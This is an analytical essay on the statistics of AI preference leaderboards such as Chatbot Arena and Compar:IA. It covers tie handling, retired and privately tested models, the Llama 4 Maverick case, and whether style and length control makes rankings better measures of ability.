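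$$w = s\,d + 0.5\,(1 - d)$$

and the rating gap is

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{w}{1 - w}$$

Take a stronger model that wins two-thirds of the decisive votes:

| Decisive votes | Stronger model's average score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60.8% | 77 points |
| 57% | 59.5% | 67 points |

The gap shrinks by ten points because voters reject both answers more often. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, decisive votes would fall by eight percentage points in about five months.

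These losses can add up. If five such gaps separate a model from the reference model and voters compare only neighbouring models, its rating falls by almost 50 points. In practice, Arena fits old and new votes together, so with equal numbers from the two periods, the gap in the example would be about 72 points.

A new model that only the harsher voters have judged would have a lead of 67 points instead of 77, so this kind of leak makes progress look smaller. It may barely affect the newest models, though, if their answers are good enough that voters rarely reject them.

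Leaving out the votes without a winner would stop the leak in this example. The gap would be 120 points in both rows, since the stronger model wins two decisive votes out of three each time. Another option is to give ties their own place in the model, as Ameli et al., in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, do. In the Rao–Kupper model, an older method of this kind, the chance of a win is

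$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - \eta)}}$$

where $x$ is the difference in strength and $\eta$ is a threshold that the difference has to clear. A higher $\eta$ means more ties. Fitted to the two rows above, this model gives gaps of 88 and 83 points on the 400-point scale. That removes about half of the leak, because the threshold absorbs part of the rise in votes without a winner.

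### How Arena counts votes now

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, and both published copies of the older code treat "both are bad" the same way. LMArena's *arena rank*, another page about the current software, confirms that the site still uses Bradley–Terry for its leaderboards but doesn't specify how it counts these votes. The older ratings therefore certainly used the half-win rule, and today's probably do too.

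Some newer votes can't be ties. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into comparisons of two randomly chosen models. Votes from these comparisons have counted towards the leaderboards since May 2026. Arena discards the vote if the user skips it, so every remaining vote picks a winner.

This can undo the leak or reverse it. If one vote in five came from these chats and the stronger model still won two-thirds of decisive votes, the decisive share in the example would rise from 57% to about 66%. The gap would return to 77 points, even though the voters were as harsh as before. Arena doesn't publish enough to calculate the actual effect, but it warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes from March to May.

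The new votes had their own biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

### New opponents and missing ones

Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that a model's score reflects its performance against the other models in the pool. Adding a new model can therefore change an old model's rating, even when a reference model fixes the scale. For example, model A beats the reference model 64% of the time and is rated 100 points above it. Model B is then added and beats each of them 64% of the time.

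No set of Bradley–Terry ratings fits all three results, since the first two imply that A and B are equally strong. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit puts A about 67 points above the reference model and B about 133. A's rating has fallen by about 33 points, although its record against the reference model hasn't changed. This can easily happen if B's writing style does especially well against A's.

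Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that retiring models can also make ratings unreliable, because it can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that this affects open models most. They examined 243 public models on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that the site had silently stopped showing 205 of them, while it officially listed only 47 as retired. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

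One assumption behind leaderboard ratings is that the chance of one model beating another stays the same. A change in the mix of prompts can break this assumption. An old model that is good at conversation but poor at programming may have earned its rating when most prompts were conversational. If programming questions later became common, it would lose more often. But if the site has already retired the model, it gets no new votes, so its rating stays too high for the current mix of prompts.

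Ratings of old and new models are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Without one, adding 100 points to every old model's rating would fit the votes equally well. If the only connection is a single pair of models with 100 votes, its standard error is about 35 points, and that uncertainty affects every rating gap between an old model and a new one.

Arena keeps votes on retired models in its calculation, which helps preserve the chains but also retains the judgments of people who voted long before the site had the more than 10 million monthly users it claims for 2026. Arena gives a vote more weight when the two models in it have been compared less often. Retired models can't collect new votes, so judgments from 2023 may have more influence than their share of the votes.

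### Private tests and training on Arena data

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. They argue that choosing the best of many scores biases the published rating upwards.

A rough calculation shows how much luck this could add. If 27 equally good variants get 1,000 votes each, the standard error of each rating is about 10 points, and the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the winner collects 3,000 more votes after its release, the excess shrinks to about 5 points. Its rating falls by about 15 points, and someone watching the leaderboard might conclude that the model got worse or that voters tired of it.

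The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered also differed from the one people could download. Arena called the entered version a "customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Arena added the downloadable version as a separate entry and changed its policy.

Training on Arena data is a larger concern for comparisons over time. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a gain of about 200 points on the Bradley–Terry scale against the same opponent. The effect on real leaderboard ratings may be smaller, since ArenaHard is a separate test.

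New models can learn from data like this and move closer to voters' taste. An unchanged model would then lose to them more often, even if that taste stayed the same. The new models' gain would be real for the kinds of prompts and voters that Arena attracts, but it might not carry over to other uses.

### What Arena accepts

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* meet some of them:

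| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena publishes the score of every public model it tests. Developers can withdraw private variants and receive those scores privately. |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several variants. The policy sets no number. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or several companies offer cheaper and better ones. It sets no shares. |
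| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. |
| Disclose all retirements | Arena keeps a public list of retired models. |

If a model's score includes votes from private testing, Arena also labels it preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The label warns readers that the score may fall as described above, but the scores of the rejected variants remain private.

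Arena responds that its weighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model is sampled. Weighting can correct for having too many votes on some pairs of models, but it can't supply votes on pairs that were never compared. It also can't make the votes from 2023 and 2026 come from the same voters judging responses to the same prompts.

### Changes to the leaderboard itself

Arena's changelog lists several other changes that could move an old model's score. In July 2025 the site strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Two months later it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently and warned that scores might change more for models with few votes. Arena also found that rankings shift when it adjusts for style.

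A model's rank can change while its score stays the same. LMArena used to show the best rank that a model's margin of error allowed, which favoured models with few votes. It now ranks models by score and shows the range of possible ranks separately. With this change, a model with the fifth-highest score and a margin wide enough to overlap with the four above it would have dropped from first place to fifth.

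### Finding the voters' share

None of these archived ratings isolates a change in voters' standards. Most of the fall in spring 2023 came from changes in the pool, and the GPT-4 test suggests that people did prefer the March version. To look for an effect of changed standards, researchers could take models that received votes in two periods and fit ratings for each period separately, using the same software and reference model. They would include only pairs of models compared in both periods, give each pair the same weight both times, and count only decisive votes.

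Differences between the two sets of ratings could still come from changed prompts or from companies serving their models differently. Any difference caused by voters would also have to be fairly large to detect. With 1,000 decisive votes on a pair in each period, the rating gap would have to move by about 30 points to stand out from chance. Detecting a ten-point move, the size of the leak in the example, would take about ten times as many votes.

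## Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* attributed part of this to presentation and introduced *style control*. This method adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression, so that a model's rating no longer includes the average benefit of writing long, heavily formatted answers.

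Style control is the main way leaderboards correct for raters' taste in style, which still affects the results of a joint rating. LMSYS designed it to compare models, not to track whether voters' taste was changing.

### Length control on AlpacaEval

Style control had a forerunner in AlpacaEval, an automated test with 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 judges the tested model's answer against one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

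This judge favored long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model for shorter or longer answers and compared these with its normal answers. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on model $m$ against baseline $b$ for instruction $x$:

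$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The first two terms are the models' strengths. In the length term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so 2,000 extra words have little more effect than 1,000. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

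Dubois and colleagues treat length as a *mediator*, meaning that the choice of model affects the answer's length, which in turn affects the verdict. A model's win rate therefore has a direct part, which comes from the content, and an indirect part, which comes through length. Setting the length term to zero removes the indirect part. Whether to remove it depends on what one wants to measure. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

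With length control, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same instructions about detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

Arena's own ranking had no style control at the time, so the closer correlation suggests that the automated judge had liked length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were indifferent to length.

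### From two answers to a style difference

People were not indifferent, as LMSYS found when it applied a similar correction to human votes. It measured four features of every answer:

- length in tokens, the word pieces that models read and write
- the number of headers
- the number of bold passages
- the number of list items

For each feature, LMSYS took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum:

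$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

The division makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.02 (ignoring the sign) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The division also makes one header against none count the same as twenty against none, since both give exactly 1.

LMSYS then normalised the results to put the four features on one scale. The usual way is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that a typical difference is about 1 for every feature. With $z_k$ for the normalised difference in feature $k$, the regression is

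$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

The model strengths $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ come out of the same fit. Without the sum, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in natural units. LMSYS fitted it with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
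| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Multiplying a coefficient by about 174 converts it to points on the 400-point scale. In the first column, a typical difference in length is worth 43 points, while typical differences in all three kinds of formatting together are worth only 13. But without length in the regression, the formatting features are worth 37 points. Heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of formatting from the effect of length.

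### One battle with numbers

Suppose model B is 40 points stronger than model A after style control. In one battle, A writes 600 tokens with plenty of formatting, and B writes 300 tokens with little. LMSYS's post doesn't list the standard deviations, so the ones here are made up:

| Feature | A | B | Difference ÷ sum | Standard deviation | Normalised | × coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
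| Tokens | 600 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.332 |
| List items | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.048 |
| Bold passages | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The last column adds up to 0.430, or about 75 points in A's favour. Subtracting B's 40 points leaves A 35 points ahead, so A should win 55% of such battles. If both answers had the same length and formatting, B would win 56%. If the two models' answers always differed like this, the ordinary leaderboard would put A 35 points ahead, and the style-controlled one would put B 40 points ahead.

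The regression can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in style. If model A always writes more than model B, the model strengths can absorb the average effect of the extra length. The length coefficient therefore depends mostly on whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual for that pairing.

### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS published the ranks of twenty leading models with and without the correction. Several models shared a rank, because their margins of error overlapped. Six of them moved like this:

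| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The changes fit the suspicion about GPT-4o-mini and Claude. On the harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose from fourth to third on the harder prompts.

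Older models were also more likely to rise in rank when style was controlled for, a pattern LMSYS didn't discuss. Of the five models in the full table from before May 2024, four rose. Of the eleven from July and August 2024, two rose, four stayed the same and five fell. Part of the newer models' lead on the ordinary leaderboard therefore seems to have come from style. Twenty models are too few to be sure, and we can't tell from the ranks whether voters' taste stayed the same and developers catered to it, or voters came to like what newer models wrote.

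### Tone, emoji and the current default

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extended the method to tone. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added terms to the regression for these tones and for the number of emoji.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't control for which models wrote the answers, and stronger models may also be more cheerful. In the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the one for length. It was 0.042 without length and formatting in the regression, so some of the apparent effect of tone comes from the length and formatting of cheerful answers. Emoji made almost no difference.

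Voters chose very negative answers over mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a fuller copy of the post, suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. A control for tone would treat some of those wins as bias.

LMArena said it would soon add the control to all categories of the leaderboard, but its changelog, which goes back to July 2025, doesn't mention it. Arena's public explanation of style control still lists the original four features.

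Style control now seems to be the default for text. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site extends the Bradley–Terry model to control for style. When Arena made ratings without style control the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, it explained that style affects votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. A user's complaint also suggests this. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti noted that a model in the site's top ten was missing from Arena's published set of style-controlled text ratings.

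A visitor who compares a text rating from early 2024 with one from 2026 is probably comparing a rating without style control to one with it. A model's rating could have changed between the two dates just because style control became the default.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that people couldn't download

The specially tuned model that Meta entered in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena. This put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

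After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, as Willison also documents. The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post placing it 32nd, and reports that it ranked below older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Voters judged the two versions close together in time, so a change in their taste can't explain a gap of thirty places. Meta had tuned one version to suit the voters. If voters had instead come to prefer a style that models already had, the leaderboard could look the same, since a newer model would overtake older ones either way. But that change in taste would also raise the ratings of unchanged models that already wrote in the favoured style, which Meta's tuning of one model could not do.

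The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place when users turned on style control. Length and the three kinds of formatting, weighted as the average voter weighted them, therefore accounted for little of its lead over the version ranked 32nd, though it's not clear where that version would have ranked with style control.

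The rest of the gap may have come from features the control left out. A commenter on thezvi, an AI newsletter, complained that nearly every Maverick answer opened by praising the user's question. That is one person's impression, but the experimental version also fell when LMArena added tone and emoji to the regression. Meta's tuning may also have made the answers more useful in conversation, and a style control should not remove that improvement.

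Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who offer a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This rule prevents a repeat of the Maverick case more reliably than style control could, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning the released model to voters' taste.

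### When length is part of a good answer

The main objection to style control is that longer or more structured answers are often better. LMSYS itself gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be correct. The length coefficient then includes some of the effect of quality, and style control removes that effect from the scores of models that tend to write such answers.

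Short answers cause a similar problem. If a model refuses a reasonable request in one sentence, voters reject the answer because it doesn't help them, but the regression may attribute part of the loss to the answer's length. LMSYS mentioned refusal words as a possible additional feature but didn't include them among the four it used.

Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme version of this on AlpacaEval. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that this model would do well if its answers were longer. Its win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large length effects reduced the rate to 12.2%, which is still too high, at more than three times the rate without length control.

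Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, also runs a preference leaderboard called Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style control for length, formatting and loading time. Some OpenAI models, such as o3, often returned answers without formatting when Scale AI called them through the API. Correcting for this moved o3 from ninth to fifth place, which seems fair because missing formatting is weak evidence of how well a model answers.

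People preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering dropped from second place to seventh. But Claude's reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, so the correction probably removed some credit for real quality. Scale AI acknowledges that features it did not record could explain the preferences it found.

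Defenders of style control can reply that it removes only the average benefit of length. If a model's long answers win more often than long answers usually do, its rating still reflects the difference. Anyone can also make a model's answers longer, so a ranking that rewards length is a poor guide to ability. On AlpacaEval, the uncorrected win rate of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% just because the prompt asked for more detail.

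Both points are right, but neither shows how much of the length coefficient is bias. In the worked battle, length gave A an advantage of about 58 points. If half of that reflected useful content, the correction would remove 29 points too many, and B's true lead would be 11 points instead of 40. It seems safest to read the two leaderboards as a range. The ordinary rating gives full credit for the four features and the controlled rating gives none, so a model's quality, including any useful structure, should lie between them. The range doesn't cover tone or anything else the regression leaves out.

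An experiment could narrow the range. Voters could compare two versions of the same answer, either with headings and lists versus plain paragraphs, or concise versus padded without new information. Any preference would then come from the presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but LMArena's 2025 work on tone was again observational. Researchers could also check whether corrected rankings agree better with tests that have an answer key, as some have done for the French platform Compar:IA.

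### One coefficient for every year

Style control has another weakness when used to compare old and new models. It estimates one coefficient for each feature from all the votes together, which assumes that voters in 2023 valued length as much as voters in 2026 did.

If voters' taste has changed, the coefficient is roughly an average over the years. Suppose the coefficient for a typical difference in length was 0.15 among voters in 2023 and 0.35 among voters in 2026, and half of the votes come from each year. The regression would estimate about 0.25. A new model whose answers are longer than its rivals' by a typical amount would gain 61 points with the 2026 voters, but style control would subtract only 43. The remaining 17 or so would stay in its rating and look like better content. In 2023, a model with the same difference in length would have gained 26 points and lost the same 43, so its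 corrected rating would be too low.

If voters' preference for long answers grew over time, the leaderboard would therefore still favour new models after style control, although by less than the ordinary leaderboard does. If voters instead came to care less about length, as the conference reviewers did about elaborate vocabulary, style control would lower the scores of new models that write long answers too much.

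Nobody seems to have published these coefficients year by year or month by month. The nearest thing is the pair of estimates from the two posts:

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The results tentatively suggest that voters' taste hardly changed in eight months and that, if anything, they cared slightly less about length. However, the later regression also included tone and emoji, and may have attributed some of length's effect to them. LMArena's normalisation may also have differed, because the spread of answer lengths changes as new models arrive. Neither post gives margins of error.

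The two estimates probably also share many votes, since Arena normally fits its ratings to all the votes it has collected. If half of the votes in the April fit were new, and the value of length had risen from 0.25 to 0.30 among those recent voters, the fit would have shown only 0.275. The figures are good evidence against a sudden, large change in taste, but not against a slow one.

A change in the coefficients wouldn't prove that taste had changed, either. Arena's exception for search suggests that people value style differently for different tasks. If the share of programming questions rises and programmers care less about length, the coefficient for length will fall even if nobody's taste has changed. Estimates for different periods would have to use the same kinds of prompts.

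LMSYS released the votes, the style measurements and its code with the 2024 post, so other researchers could fit the coefficients separately for each month up to then. For later months, they would depend on the samples of votes that Arena chooses to publish.

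## The French arena Compar:IA: do style-adjusted rankings measure ability better?

Adjusting a leaderboard for style changes the ranking, but the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Testing its accuracy requires a measure of ability that doesn't come from preference votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used seven benchmarks to test rankings from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, before and after adjusting for style. In most comparisons, the adjusted rankings agreed slightly less with the benchmarks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

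Compar:IA works much like Chatbot Arena, and users can continue the conversation with both models before they vote. It opened in October 2024. The platform's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), reports 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which adjusts its public ranking for style by default, so the result doesn't support the platform's own practice.

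### Bold text, length and vocabulary

The study uses 137,293 votes on French conversations in which the user picked a winner. In 11% of them, the conversation continued after the vote. The team rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted, so that no vote would be linked to text the voter hadn't seen.

They then measured five kinds of formatting, answer length, and several language features. The most important language feature is vocabulary variety, measured as the average share of different words within a 50-word window that slides along the answer. This average hardly depends on the answer's length.

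The regression is the same kind that LMSYS used, fitted to 116 models. It uses the difference between the two answers on each feature, whereas LMSYS divided that difference by the sum of the two values, so the coefficients can't be compared directly. Each coefficient gives the change in an answer's odds of winning when it exceeds the other by one standard deviation on that feature. In an otherwise even match, 11% higher odds mean a 52.6% chance of winning.

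| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The full model uses only the 127,092 battles that have every measurement. On those same battles, the estimated effect of bold text was 20.4% before the team added length and language to the model, so the drop to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

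The figures shrink because the features tend to occur together. If every answer with bold text also had lists, we could estimate their combined effect from the votes, but not how much each contributed. In practice, a few answers have one without the other, and the estimated split depends heavily on those. Estimating each feature alone gives it credit for the others too. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all five kinds of formatting would have about double the odds of winning by the figures in the first column, but only 44% higher odds by those in the second.

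The figure for length is especially hard to interpret. The full model also contains a cruder measure of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer because common words repeat, so its coefficient of −26.3% probably includes part of the benefit of length. Length also mattered much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%).

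The effect of vocabulary variety was more robust, but it may reflect content rather than style. A specific answer uses a wider range of words than one that repeats generalities. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names, the coefficient was still 13.3%. Technical terms could account for some of the rest. If so, the full adjustment removes credit that models received for giving more information.

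### Models that moved dozens of places

With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved ten places or more. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and two models from the French company Mistral, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, fell 35 and 33. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. The models that fell use heavy formatting, and several that rose are more concise.

When many models have similar ratings, a small change in a model's rating can move it many places in the ranking. The ratings before and after the full adjustment still correlate at 0.93, and adjusting for formatting alone reversed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of battles.

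In LMSYS's 2024 figures, older models were more likely to rise. The French results fit that pattern only loosely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which date from April 2025 or earlier, all rose, and the three models that fell the most came out later. But GPT-5.3, a 2026 model, rose the most.

On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Agreement with a reader's expectation that GPT-5.3 is the better model doesn't show that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. For another pair, style control widened a gap that conflicts with benchmark results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (154.9 against 140.3), but it ranked ten places below Flash without style control and 15 places below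 with it.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

For a broader test, the team calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings across all models whose exact version also had a benchmark score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Formatting only | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
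| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. But many of the same models appear in several benchmarks, so these results aren't independent, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the change excludes zero. For the Epoch index, the interval for formatting control runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The interval for the full adjustment, from −0.199 to +0.005, comes closest to excluding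 zero.

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has shown that the adjusted rankings measure capability better, which seems right. The main comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium because they had no matching score in the Epoch index, though people would most like to check these models because they moved so far on the live site. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics, science and programming. A rough keyword count classed only about 7% of the French prompts as code and 1% as mathematics, while a third asked for an explanation. A model could deserve a higher rank for explaining things well without scoring higher on FrontierMath.

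The lower correlations also don't show that the unadjusted ranking is fairer. Suppose that models with high benchmark scores also tend to format heavily, and that voters care only about formatting. The unadjusted ranking would still agree with the benchmarks, and adjusting for formatting would remove that agreement, even though no voter had rewarded ability. In the French data, a model's average formatting does correlate with its unadjusted rating, at 0.60. But that rating comes from the same votes, so it can't show whether models that format heavily are more capable or just better liked.

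The team also compared the French rankings with LMArena's. Adjusting for formatting raised all four correlations slightly, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 with LMArena's overall ranking without style control, but again none of the changes was clearly more than chance. Closer agreement with another set of preferences is weak evidence that a ranking measures ability better, since both groups of voters may share the same tastes.

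### Tiers and weeks

Two further analyses might seem relevant to whether taste changes over time. In the first, the team divided the models into three tiers by unadjusted rating and estimated the effect of formatting within each tier. The estimated effect of bold was 20.3% in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. The effect of lists fell from +13.8% in the bottom tier to −5.4% in the top tier.

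The tiers sort models by rating, not date, so they don't measure change over time, but they show how a site-wide coefficient could change while voters' taste stayed the same. If a site replaced its weakest models with strong ones, the average value of bold would probably fall, even if every voter still judged each kind of battle as before. The value of bold also varied by subject, from 15.0% in conversations about education to 63.7% in those about politics, although the figures for smaller subjects are imprecise.

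In the second analysis, the team drew whole calendar weeks at random, with some weeks appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeated the regression 500 times. The 95% interval for bold was 8.7% to 13.3%, almost the same as when they drew single battles, so a few unusual weeks didn't produce the result.

Drawing weeks at random doesn't test for drift, because it ignores their order. Suppose the value of bold had climbed steadily from 6% to 16% over the roughly 90 weeks between the site's launch and the July 2026 release. The average would still be 11%. If votes were spread evenly, the weekly figures would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, which contributes 2.9/√90, or about 0.3 points, to a standard error of about 1.2. Because standard errors combine as squares, the interval would grow by less than a tenth of a point on each side, too little to notice.

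The team has published its measurements with a timestamp for every vote, so other researchers could test whether the effect of bold text on votes changed over time. The data contain no user identifiers, so researchers couldn't check whether the same people were voting.

### Clinicians and the users of Scale AI's app

Two smaller leaderboards have made similar adjustments. In one, *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and gave 1,571 preferences. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose the most, by 50 points, but stayed second from last.

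Wu and colleagues concluded that length contributed little once they controlled for other features. Its coefficient was 0.118, compared with 0.249 in LMSYS's 2024 regression, which normalised the features in a similar way. But the interval, −0.07 to 0.32, includes LMSYS's figure, so clinicians may care about length as much as Arena's voters do.

The clinicians' formatting coefficients are +0.631 for bold and −0.399 for lists. Clinicians may like bold text and dislike lists, but when two features usually appear together, as bold and lists do, a regression on few votes can easily put one coefficient too high and the other too low. The sum, about 0.23, is a safer estimate of the combined effect of a typical difference in both.

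Comparing preferences with expert criteria provides better evidence that preferences can mislead. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in its clinical comparisons, the winning answers were longer and preference ratings were negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. This is a reason to distrust the unadjusted votes, but it doesn't show that adjusting for length would rank the safer models highest.

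On Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. When Scale AI applied all its style controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth place. Scale AI presents the controls as a way to measure underlying capability, but its report doesn't compare the original or the adjusted ranking with an outside test.

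Scale AI also has a commercial interest, since it supplies training data. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, or similar data less than 60 days old, but it can supply the similar data after that. A developer could use that data to train its next model to please the same kind of user. If the model then ranked higher on Showdown, that would help Scale AI advertise both the leaderboard and the data.

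### The same content with different formatting

Like LMSYS in 2024, Zilinskas and colleagues want a randomised trial in which arenas add or remove formatting without changing the content.

In the full model, the estimated effect of bold text was 15.8% when the user had sent only one message before voting, but only 3.1% after several messages. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text and headers may help most when a voter has seen little else of the two models. But people who continue a conversation may also have different questions or habits. In addition, the study counts bold passages over the whole conversation, so the same number of extra passages is a smaller part of what those voters have read. Randomly assigning the formatting would deal with the differences between users if the site chose it independently of their decision to continue.

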